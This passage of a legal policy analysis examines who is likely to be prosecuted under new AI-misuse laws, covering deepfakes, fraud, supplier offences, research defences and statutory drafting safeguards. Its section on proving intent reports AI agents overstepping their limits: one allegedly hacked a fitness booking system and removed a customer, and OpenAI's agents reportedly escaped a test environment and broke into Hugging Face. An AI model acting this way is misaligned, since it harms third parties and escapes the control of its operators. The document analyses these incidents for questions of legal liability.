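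Where police answer to the government, critics are easier to prosecute. In Bangladesh, Riaz found that ruling-party supporters, police and other officials brought 60% of the cases with a known complainant. Starting from that figure, the forecast for these groups' share is lower, at half, because the 2025 ordinance's limits on who may complain should keep out some party activists, though police can still file cases themselves. Some defendants will be people who invent disasters for advertising money, like the man in Gansu.

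### Fraud and hacking

Heavier penalties for AI use will mostly fall on people prosecutors could already convict. The Justice Department's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026) describes a typical example, a Florida man who used AI to imitate a popular online streamer's voice and defrauded investors of about $260,000 in cryptocurrency. His victims may never have met him, but federal agents could arrest him because he lived in the United States.

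The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4667* (2025), as introduced, would add far more than that. Anyone who possesses or uses an AI system with intent to commit another crime would get eight years on top of the sentence for that crime. A man who received 47 months for the fraud would face 143 months, about three times as long. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, warned that the bill's definition of AI would cover sorting a spreadsheet and so expose small-business owners to the extra eight years.

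That warning is probably right about the wording but less useful as a forecast. Prosecutors can bring the charge only against someone who intended a crime, so an honest shopkeeper has little to fear. A bookkeeper who hides a theft in a spreadsheet is a more likely defendant, and the threat of eight extra years would give her a strong reason to plead guilty.

The prediction that hacking defendants will be young, low-skilled and domestic combines traits that have not usually gone together. In Crawford and Jensen's sample of convicted British hackers, the skilled offenders were younger than the low-skilled ones. AI might make young, low-skilled offenders more common by letting teenagers attempt attacks they could not have written themselves. The Japanese schoolboys only partly fit this pattern, since some of them already had skills.

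The domestic part of the forecast is more certain. Companies can give police access logs, but logs alone don't enable police to arrest a member of a foreign intelligence service. Insiders who misuse valid passwords will also remain common among computer-misuse defendants, because they don't need AI to open files.

### Suppliers and developers

Prosecutors sometimes reach foreign suppliers. A Ukrainian developer spent a year in American custody for running OnlyFake, a website that used AI to produce false identity documents, and a Manhattan judge decided that was enough punishment (Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*). The operator of a nudify service faces the same risk if he travels to a country that will extradite him. But each such case takes a long investigation to prosecute one defendant.

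Seizing a website is easier than arresting its owner. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized domains that carried fake nude images of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). A government that measures success by sites removed may see little need for many arrests. The forecast of fewer than 20 convictions could still be too low if British police used the planned offence of supplying a nudification tool against people who only resell or share apps.

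Large AI developers are easy to find, but prosecutors would have to prove what a particular manager or engineer knew. Regulators and private plaintiffs usually have less to prove. Florida opened a criminal investigation in April 2026 into AI's role in a shooting at Florida State University. In June it filed a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and it has since proposed new criminal legislation, according to Forkast, a news site. The suit accuses them of deceptive business practices, a much less serious accusation than murder.

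Some legislators want to punish developers directly. National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a state bill, introduced in December 2025, that would make training a model to behave in certain ways one of the most serious felonies. The prohibited behaviours include encouraging suicide, but also things most chatbots do. If such a law survived a constitutional challenge, a local prosecutor looking for publicity could charge a well-known executive. This is the main way the last forecast in the table could turn out to be wrong.

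### Proving intent when an AI agent acts

Prosecutors can treat an AI agent as a tool if its user told it to break into a computer. Federal policy assumes that a person is directing the agent. Forkast's *Who Is the Defendant When an AI Agent Acts Autonomously* points out that a June 2026 executive order, which made AI misuse a priority for federal prosecutors, refers to people "employing" agents to gain unlawful access.

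Prosecution is harder when the user's original request was lawful. In Australia, a user asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a prosecutor would have to show that the user knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. Wanting a place in the class doesn't prove that, but the saved conversation might if it showed that he watched the agent try stolen passwords and told it to continue.

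In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that Amazon was unlikely to win the hacking claims in its lawsuit against Perplexity, whose browser assistant shops on websites for its users. The court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026)). The law firm ZwillGen notes that the court also found that an AI agent is not a person under the hacking statute, so it cannot have the required intent.

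This was an early-stage civil case, and it does not make users guilty of whatever their agents do. A prosecutor would still have to prove the user's knowledge. The judges left open whether Perplexity had changed how its assistant identified itself after Amazon blocked it. The legal blog internetcases argues that a company that designs an agent to defeat a particular restriction should be easier to hold responsible than one that sells a general-purpose assistant. That distinction seems sensible, but it will protect the maker of a general-purpose agent that gets past a password without being designed to.

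Accidents by AI developers raise the same problem of intent. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands. Ryan Calo, a law professor, also thought a criminal case was unlikely to succeed. He said the company would have to be at least reckless, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026). The FBI director, Kash Patel, suggested that investigators should pursue people who build models to commit crimes, the Associated Press reported.

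The opposing argument gets stronger with each incident, because a company can no longer call an escape a surprise after several have happened, as Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, thinks. This is a good argument for recklessness or negligence, but the main hacking offence requires intentional access, and a company can know that agents sometimes break into computers without intending a particular agent to break into a particular computer.

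A Senate bill would close part of that gap. It would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack (葉, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, 2026). One sponsor, Chris Murphy, said executives might go to prison. His Republican co-sponsor, Josh Hawley, disagrees with much of his party and the White House on the issue (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). The chance that Congress enacts the developer offence by the end of 2028 is perhaps 10%.

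Scholars disagree about who will be blamed. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, worry that an agent's independence will shield the user, the deployer and the developer, and propose that courts use the agent's goals and safety design as evidence of human fault. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, would make users, and workers whom an agent hires for physical tasks, strictly liable for commonly known risks, so that prosecutors need not prove intent. He would also hold developers accountable through corporate duties and strict-liability offences.

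Experience with self-driving cars suggests that prosecutors will charge the person closest to the harm. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who was supposed to be watching the road, and decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. If an American or British court convicts somebody by the end of 2028 over a computer break-in that an AI agent chose to carry out, there is about an 80% chance that the first person convicted will be a user or operator of the agent, not an employee of its developer.

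### What could break the comparison

In many older cases, the victim could name the offender. AI makes strangers easier to target, because an offender needs only a public photograph or a few seconds of speech. If offenders choose strangers, the share of former partners and classmates among offenders will fall much faster than their share among defendants. The laws would then appear to work well against local offenders while most of the harm went unpunished.

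Records could have the opposite effect. In October 2026 sheriff's deputies in Texas accused a teenager of uploading AI-generated child-abuse material after TikTok reported it to the national clearing house (CBS News' *North Texas teen accused of possessing, uploading AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (2026)). The report did not depend on a classmate or parent noticing anything. Such reports can expose strangers as easily as schoolboys, although offenders abroad are still hard to arrest and use of a private model produces no report.

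Police will also use AI, which could help them link anonymous accounts, translate foreign messages and search seized devices. But in the selection model's worked example, strangers would become the majority of defendants only if police identified more than half of them. AI searches of phones might increase the number of local defendants, since police would find deepfakes on the devices of people they had arrested for something else. Mistaken claims that an image is fake, as in Raffaela Spone's case, could also become more common if officers trust unreliable detection software.

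Political attention can change the mix of defendants quickly. Reports to the Korean police jumped after the press exposed the Telegram chat rooms. A similar scandal about elderly victims of voice cloning would bring in a different group of suspects, so a forecast based on one year's defendants could soon be out of date.

### Race and class

The older evidence does not support a forecast about race, because the American and English studies of charging conflict. In the US Sentencing Commission's data, technology offenders were more likely to be white than other federal offenders, but the share who were Black was rising.

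AI could move the figures in either direction. It reduces the need for technical education, so defendants may become more like other fraud offenders. But company reports do not depend on where police patrol, which might reduce one source of racial disparity, though officers could reintroduce disparity when they choose which reports to follow up.

The effect of class is even harder to forecast, because almost nobody records it. Wealthier families can hire a lawyer early, and a private school may deal with a deepfake internally, as the school in Lancaster did for months. Poorer pupils may have more contact with police officers stationed in their schools. These are reasons to expect poorer teenagers to face more charges for the same conduct, but no published data on deepfake cases can confirm this.

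## Drafting choices that change who is charged

Better wording can change what happens to the people police find, though it cannot help police trace a stranger. Suppose a legislature passes a broad clause that punishes "whoever knowingly makes or shares a sexual deepfake of a person without consent". The clause could apply to five hypothetical people.

- The classmate is a 14-year-old boy who uses a free app to make a fake nude picture of two girls in his year, and sends it to three friends.
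- The victim is one of those girls. She forwards the picture to a teacher as evidence, without asking the other girl.
- The former partner is a man who makes a fake sexual video of his ex-girlfriend and sends it to her employer.
- The researcher tests whether an image model will refuse to undress real people. It does not refuse, so she now has several such pictures on her computer.
- The operator runs a nudify site from a country that does not extradite its citizens.

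The classmate and the former partner are plainly guilty. The researcher is too, because she knew what she was making, unless the people in the photographs had agreed. The victim can argue that she consented to sharing her own image, if a court accepts that a 14-year-old can consent, but she also shared the other girl's image without asking. The operator has a better defence than the researcher, because his customers upload the photographs and he may never see the results. The clause puts the four people whom police can easily find at risk of a charge, including the researcher and the victim, who did nothing wrong, and it may miss the operator, who did harm on the largest scale.

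### Proof of intent or harm

A legislature could require proof that the accused meant to hurt someone. English law already does this for the more serious form of sharing, which the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* defines as sharing "with the intention of causing B alarm, distress or humiliation". If the model clause used those words, it would not cover the victim, who wanted help, or the researcher, who wanted to test a model. It would still cover the former partner, and whatever he wrote to the employer would help to prove his intent.

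But the classmate may now escape conviction if he can persuade a court that he wanted to amuse his friends and hoped the girls would never see the picture. The operator may escape too, since he only wanted to be paid. The same section of the English Act has a second serious offence, for sharing with the aim that the sharer "or another person" obtains sexual gratification. That offence fits the operator, whose customers want sexual gratification, and perhaps the classmate.

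England's 2015 law required proof that the defendant intended to cause distress, so men who traded pictures in secret committed no offence, but charges did not rise when Parliament dropped the requirement in 2024. An intent requirement lets some abusers escape, but probably fewer than its critics feared. It could let more escape in deepfake cases, because people who make deepfakes for their own use have no reason to tell the victim. Under the Take It Down Act, prosecutors in cases with adult victims can prove actual harm instead of intent.

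Parliament took a different approach in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which made it an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult. Motive does not matter, but the accused has a defence if they can prove they had a "reasonable excuse". This helps the researcher less than an intent element, which would require prosecutors to show that she meant harm. With only a defence, police may arrest her and seize her computers, and she has to justify herself afterwards. She can avoid the problem by using photographs of colleagues who consent, because the English offence applies only if the person depicted did not consent and the accused did not reasonably believe that they did.

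### An exception for the person shown

The 2025 Act applies to an image of "another person". That wording would have protected S.K., the Maryland girl who sent a video of herself. It excludes almost no harmful conduct, since a person who spreads a fake picture of themselves rarely harms anybody else. If the model clause used the same wording, the victim could forward her own image to anyone without violating it.

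She would still be at risk of prosecution over the other girl's image. To protect her fully, the clause needs an exception for people who share a picture to report it, seek help or give evidence, as the Take It Down Act has. Someone could send the picture to friends and call it a report, so the exception should cover only sharing with people who can act on the report, such as teachers, police, lawyers and platforms.

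Exceptions work only if legislators put them in the right statute. The English creation offence covers images that appear to show an adult, while pictures of children fall under the Protection of Children Act 1978, which has no exception for the child shown. A 14-year-old who forwards a fake nude of herself would have to rely on that Act's "legitimate reason" defence, or on police guidance that treats her as a person involved rather than a suspect. Other exemptions in English law would help none of the five. The Online Safety Act 2023, for example, protects someone who shares a photograph taken in a public place where the person shown had no reasonable expectation of privacy.

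### Age rules and offences for minors

Under the two English statutes, a man who makes a sexual deepfake of an adult woman faces at most six months in prison, but the maximum for making an indecent image of a child, including a fake one, is ten years. On paper, a boy of 14 who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate therefore faces a much graver charge than a man of 40 who makes one of an adult woman. Youth courts cannot impose anything like ten years, and prosecutors must take the boy's age into account, but a conviction would still be for an offence designed for adults who abuse children.

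Legislators can reduce the classmate's legal exposure by setting a minimum age, exempting people close in age, or creating a lesser offence. Minimum ages vary widely. At 14, he is just old enough to be prosecuted in Spain or South Korea, and four years over the minimum in England. Exemptions for people close in age make sense for sexting, where both teenagers may have agreed, but not for a deepfake that the girls never agreed to.

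Pennsylvania has had lesser offences for minors since 2012, and its 2024 AI law extended them to AI-made images. A teenager who sends a picture of themselves commits a summary offence, the lowest grade, and the judge must first consider a diversion programme. Sending a picture of another minor aged 12 or over is a misdemeanour, and a more serious one if the sender meant to torment or distress somebody. But these provisions exclude pictures of sexual intercourse and similar acts, which fall under the felony laws. The exclusion made some sense when a camera recorded what teenagers had done, but a nudify app can often produce a sex scene as easily as a nude, so a teenager's choice of setting in the app could determine whether he faces a misdemeanour or a felony.

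Under Washington State's 2024 offence of sharing fabricated intimate images, someone under 18 is guilty only if they shared the picture intentionally and maliciously. The offence therefore covers a boy who sends a picture round to humiliate a girl, but not one who passes it on thoughtlessly.

The main objection to fully exempting minors is that many of the girls targeted would have no offence to report. About six in ten of the people South Korean police catch over deepfakes are teenagers. A boy who tormented 60 girls, as in Lancaster, did more harm than many adult defendants. A lesser offence for minors avoids this problem but risks drawing in young people who would otherwise not be prosecuted, as it may with sexting. Evidence on juvenile-only offences is thin, and no state has published figures comparing outcomes for young deepfake suspects before and after such a law.

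### Warning young offenders: the National Crime Agency's scheme

Police can also warn or teach a young suspect before anybody decides on a charge. The best-documented scheme for technology offences deals with hacking. Since at least 2014 the National Crime Agency (NCA), which leads Britain's work on serious and organised crime, has arranged "cease and desist" letters, police visits or invitations to a day-long workshop for people on the edge of computer crime. Many had paid a "booter" service to knock a website or a gaming rival offline. Recipients are usually male, about 17 and not motivated by money.

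Bada, Hutchings and colleagues (2023), in *An evaluation of police interventions for cybercrime prevention*, tried to find out whether police warnings and workshops prevented cybercrime. In early 2020 the National Crime Agency forwarded their survey invitation to 182 people who had received a warning or attended a workshop since March 2018. The anonymous online survey asked how often they had done each of 14 things, such as using malicious software or cheating in games, before and after the police contact. Twenty-three people replied, about one in eight.

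Their answers were encouraging. The researchers scored each activity from 0 (never) to 4 (daily) and added up the scores.

| Group | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Attended a workshop (12 people) | 10.8 | 0.5 |
| Received only a letter or visit (11 people) | 2.6 | 0.6 |

Of the 20 people who answered the questions about their later behaviour, 14 reported none of the activities, and nobody's score went up. All 19 who rated their treatment were satisfied with it, and one wrote that without the officers he would probably be "in prison with massive fines". After the police visit, 16 of 20 said they were fairly or very aware of the Computer Misuse Act, compared with 9 of 22 before any contact. The workshops were no better than a letter or visit at reducing offending, although two participants later took up an apprenticeship or a job through them. One person had an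 extremely high score before the workshop, which explains much of the gap in the first column.

These results do not show that the warnings caused the fall. The study had no comparison group without police contact, because even its "control group" had received letters or visits. Offending normally peaks in the late teens and then declines, and a median of 13 months had passed since the first contact, so some of the fall may reflect age. Six people gave reasons for stopping that had little to do with the police, such as "Grew up..." and "too lazy tbh". One had stopped years before the officers arrived. The scores also depend on people's memory and honesty in a survey about crime that the NCA had posted to them.

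The low response rate is an even bigger problem. Six of the 20 people who answered reported some activity after the contact. The share of the 182 who carried on could therefore be anywhere from 3%, if everyone who did not answer had stopped, to 92%, if none of them had. Neither extreme is plausible, but people still attacking websites had an obvious reason not to answer. Bada and colleagues called their results preliminary and recommended a randomised trial.

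The evidence on youth crime in general is better. The systematic review by Wilson, Brennan and Olaghere found that police diversion modestly reduced reoffending among low-risk young people. If 50% of such young people reoffended after the normal process, about 44% would after police diversion.

Of the five, diversion changes the outcome only for the classmate, and it could suit him well if he has not understood what he did. A workshop on computer security careers would not help him, though, and the girls may feel that a talk with an officer is too little. Police can also warn people who should never have been warned. One of the 23 said police had not realised that his IT work required tools that criminals also use, and the researcher testing image models could easily end up in the same position. Because a letter requires no charge, no court checks whether the person did anything wrong. Net-widening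 is therefore likely unless police also record the cases in which they would once have done nothing.

### A senior prosecutor's consent

A statute can require a senior official to approve each prosecution. Under the Protection of Children Act 1978, for example, nobody may start a case without the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions. In practice an ordinary Crown prosecutor can give that consent on the Director's behalf, so the requirement mainly prevents private prosecutions.

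A stricter version would require one named official to read every file against a suspect under 18. This would probably help the victim and the researcher, because their cases look absurd to anyone who reads them in full, and it might help the classmate. But reading every file would take time, and for an offence with hundreds of young suspects the official would soon be signing forms without reading them.

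Requiring an official's consent to prosecute also protects people only if the official is willing to refuse. Hong Kong's colonial-era sedition law required written consent from the Secretary for Justice, a member of the government. In 2022 a court still convicted five speech therapists over picture books about sheep and wolves, which prosecutors read as attacks on the authorities. Consent from a minister's subordinate would offer little protection in a country where ruling-party supporters report cartoonists.

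### Graded penalties and limits on overlapping charges

England grades its sharing offences, with up to six months for the basic offence and up to two years for the more serious forms, according to Solicitors Journal's *Insufficient protection for victims of 'deepfake' media*. In the model clause, grading would separate the former partner from the classmate's friends, if the friends only passed the picture on. Grading would not help the researcher, who needs an acquittal rather than a shorter sentence.

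Dividing an offence into basic and serious versions can encourage prosecutors to charge the serious one. Under the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, a court that acquits someone of the serious offence may still convict them of the basic one. This is sensible, because otherwise a jury that doubted the motive would have to acquit someone who was guilty of the basic offence. But it also means that a prosecutor risks very little by charging the serious offence on weak evidence of motive, and the defendant may plead guilty to the basic one out of fear of the serious charge.

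Grading an offence as minor can also shorten the time available to prosecute it. English magistrates normally cannot try a minor offence more than six months after it happened, but police may find a deepfake on a phone years later. Parliament therefore extended the limit to three years for creating or requesting a deepfake, provided the case starts within six months of prosecutors having enough evidence.

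Limits on charge stacking matter most in the United States, where a second statute or a second count can add years to a prison sentence. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Blockburger v. United States* (1932), prosecutors may charge two offences for the same act if each requires proof of something the other does not. Overlapping AI-misuse laws will usually pass that test. A legislature can override the test by allowing courts to impose only one sentence for the same image.

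A law can also define what counts as one offence, which lawyers call the unit of prosecution. The Lancaster boys' 347 images and videos of 60 girls could be one offence if the unit is a course of conduct, 60 if it is a victim, or 347 if it is an image or video. Prosecutors brought 59 counts of child abuse against each boy. Charging one offence per victim seems fairest, because it includes every girl without adding charges when an app produces several versions of the same picture. No researcher appears to have measured how the unit of prosecution affects plea bargaining in technology cases, but Mayer found that prosecutors chose charges with more prison time, which suggests it would matter.

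### Defences for researchers

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 still has no research defence after 36 years. Campaigners have been asking for one since January 2020, according to a timeline in Computer Weekly. Members of Parliament have proposed amendments to several bills and withdrawn them when ministers promised progress, most recently in February 2026, as CyberUp Campaign's *Latest News* (2026) records. In written evidence published by UK Parliament, campaigners pointed out that the government's crime bill included public-interest defences for several new offences while the 1990 Act still had none.

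In May 2026 the government said it would legislate, but the plan is narrow. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported, citing people briefed on the plan, that the defence would cover only scanning of systems connected to the internet. Researchers would have to stop when they found a weakness, before confirming it was real. Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify, and they would have to do the testing themselves. About 300 of the nearly 70,000 people who work in the field, or 0.4%, held that accreditation. Nobody had settled whether tests by an AI agent would count as the researcher's own.

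The government reportedly fears that a broader defence would give criminals an excuse. Industry groups reply that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States are less restrictive and have not reported trouble prosecuting hackers. This is some evidence against the government's concern, although cases that prosecutors quietly declined to bring may go unnoticed.

Portugal has an exemption that depends on how researchers behave, not who they are. Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* lists the conditions. Researchers must report what they find and must not seek an economic advantage, breach data-protection rules, or use methods such as phishing or attacks that knock a service offline. A student could qualify in Portugal but would not in Britain. The condition about economic advantage may worry freelancers who live on the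 rewards companies pay for reported flaws. The law took effect on 3 April 2026, according to Garrigues' *New legal framework for cibersecurity*, and is so new that no one yet knows how courts will read it.

None of this helps the researcher in the example, who made images but did not break into any system. The reform relevant to her is the testing defence in Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026. Ministers told the House of Lords that anyone who tests whether a model will produce child-abuse images risks committing an offence if it does (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The Home Office minister Hanson wrote to an opposition peer that the defence could also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

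The testing exemption in the UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 protects only people whom the Secretary of State authorises, under regulations that ministers have to make. The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a power to let "relevant organisations" possess image generators for purposes such as testing. A large developer or a child-protection charity will probably get permission. A doctoral student who finds that a popular app undresses children may not get it, and if she tries the app again to make sure, she commits a serious crime. The rule is strict for a good reason, since some people who collect abuse images would claim to be doing research. That risk is smaller for images of adults, so a general defence for good-faith testing, with the images deleted afterwards, would be easier to justify.

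Defences for researchers will hardly change who is charged, because few researchers have ever faced charges. The Daily Swig's *Police in the UK lack the tools to prosecute cybercriminals* reported only 169 convictions of any kind under the Computer Misuse Act from 2010 to 2015. The benefit of these defences is that people will run tests they would otherwise not dare to run.

### Offences aimed at suppliers

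In December 2025 British ministers announced an offence of supplying nudify tools, and it took effect on 29 June 2026. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it is a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer "a thing" for use in generating fake intimate images, if a reasonable person would consider that to be its use. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Defendants have a defence if they prove they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent the thing's use without consent. Directors and managers are guilty along with their company if they agreed to the offence or knowingly let it happen.

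This covers the operator much better than the model clause does, because prosecutors don't have to show that he made a particular picture. But the Act extends to conduct abroad only for British nationals and British companies. To prosecute a foreigner working in another country, the Crown would have to argue that having customers in England meant he supplied his service there, and then get him to England. The Act may have more effect on the people he depends on. A company that unknowingly hosts the tool avoids liability only if it removes the tool promptly on learning what it is, and hosting companies often have offices that police can visit.

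The offence may also cover a classmate who sends a nudify program to his friends. A "thing" includes a program or information in electronic form, so he has arguably supplied one, and he could hardly claim to have taken all reasonable steps. The maximum sentence is six times as long as the maximum for making a deepfake of an adult. Prosecutors may never use the offence in this way, but legislators could have prevented it by limiting the offence to people who supply tools as a business or to the public.

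A companion offence in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers possessing as well as supplying tools made or adapted for creating child-abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A person has a defence if they had no cause to suspect what the tool was, or if they received it without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. The offence had not yet taken effect in July 2026.

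General-purpose image models are a harder case because a developer can argue that a reasonable person would not regard its product as a nudify tool, and that it filtered requests. The second argument gives developers a reason to test their filters, which is hard to do lawfully without the testing defence. There is no evidence yet on how either offence works. The forecast that courts will convict few operators still seems right, because the new law does not solve the problem of reaching them.

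### Publishing who was charged, and looking again

A duty to publish statistics would not immediately protect any of the five, but a legislature cannot correct misdirected enforcement it does not know about. Since 1991, English law has required ministers to publish annual information to help officials avoid discriminating by race or sex. The law does not require figures on the suspect's relationship with the victim, and Refuge had to ask 43 police forces separately to learn how intimate-image cases ended.

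A useful reporting duty would require police and prosecutors to publish, for each AI-misuse offence, the suspects' age, sex and race, their relation to the victim, whether they shared the image, and the outcome, including warnings and decisions to take no formal action. Police would also need to record which cases involved AI. In a small town, a table showing one 14-year-old boy would identify him, so officials should combine small numbers across areas or years. The Crown Prosecution Service set up its action plan on charging after university researchers analysed its records, which is modest evidence that publication leads to change.

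If a law sets a review date, someone has to read the figures. Britain's 2025 Act requires the government to report on the "reasonable excuse" defence within two years of the offence taking effect, so by early February 2028. The report must cover whether the defence works but need not consider who was charged. Two years is also short, because sexual-offence cases move slowly and early figures understate charges. In February 2026 Ben Spencer, an opposition spokesman, proposed a compulsory review, within 12 months, of the need for a research defence to computer misuse, according to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026), but members withdrew the amendment.

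An expiry date is stronger, since the law lapses unless the legislature renews it, but renewal is usually easy. Of 16 surveillance provisions in the USA PATRIOT Act that were due to expire, Congress made 14 permanent in 2006. Apart from a brief lapse in 2015, it kept renewing the other two until 2020. If a sexual-deepfake offence lapsed by accident, victims would have no crime to report, so expiry dates are better suited to speculative offences, such as those on political deepfakes.

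### Statutory limits or prosecutors' restraint

Prosecutors could decline to charge the victim and the researcher even without these safeguards, and most probably would. The Record reported that a British researcher who had entered a criminal's network while helping police told a senior officer about the legal risk, and the officer said not to worry because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Researchers object that nobody can buy insurance or instruct an employee based on such a remark.

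Prosecutors' restraint can also end, for instance if a new attorney general withdrew the 2022 US policy on good-faith researchers. A statutory exception applies to every prosecutor and gives police a reason not to arrest. An exception in Maryland's law would also have let judges throw out the case against S.K.

The case for restraint in writing exceptions is that legislators cannot foresee every situation. An exception written for one situation may protect someone it should not. The Maryland bill to exempt all minors, for example, would have protected a boy who blackmailed a classmate. A prosecutor can consider all the facts of a case. Statutes are also slow to correct, as British researchers have found.

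The choice should depend on whether legislators can describe the innocent conduct in advance. They can for the victim, since sharing one's own image and reporting a crime are easy to define and hardly ever harmful, and they can do it fairly well for the researcher. They cannot for the classmate, because the difference between a foolish boy and a cruel one is a matter of degree. For him, a lesser offence and a well-run diversion scheme leave room for judgement and limit the damage if the prosecutor judges badly.

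A redrafted clause could punish anyone who "intentionally makes or shares a sexual deepfake of another person without that person's consent or a reasonable belief in it", and exempt sharing to report the image, seek help or give evidence. Separate provisions would add a more serious offence for those who intend to cause distress, a lesser one for offenders who are minors, a defence for testing, and an offence of supplying deepfake tools to the public. Under this draft, the victim commits no offence, and the researcher has a defence if she meets its conditions. The former partner faces the more serious offence and the classmate the lesser one. The operator is also guilty of an offence, but he is still abroad.

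| Safeguard | Person protected | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of intent or harm | Victim, researcher; sometimes the classmate and operator | Some abusers escape, especially those who act in secret | Moderate: English charges did not rise after Parliament dropped the requirement |
| Exception for the person shown and for reporting | Victim | Very small | Moderate: court rulings show the effect of its absence |
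| Lesser offence for minors | Classmate | Net-widening; may seem too mild to victims | Weak: no figures before and after for deepfakes |
| Diversion before charge | Classmate | Net-widening; no court checks the facts | Moderate for youth crime, weak for hacking, none for deepfakes |
| Senior prosecutor's consent | Victim, researcher | Delay; fails if the official is partisan | Weak: individual cases |
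| Graded penalties and one count per victim | Classmate, former partner | Prosecutors may charge the higher grade to win a plea | Weak: inference from US charging patterns |
| Research and testing defences | Researcher | Some offenders may pose as researchers | Weak: few researchers ever face charges |
| Offence for suppliers | Future victims | May catch teenagers who share an app; foreign operators stay out of reach | None yet: the British offence dates from June 2026 |
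| Published figures on defendants | Nobody directly | Staff time; privacy in small areas | Weak: one action plan followed published research |
| Review or expiry date | Nobody directly | Reviews may come too early; expiry may leave a gap | Weak: legislatures usually renew |
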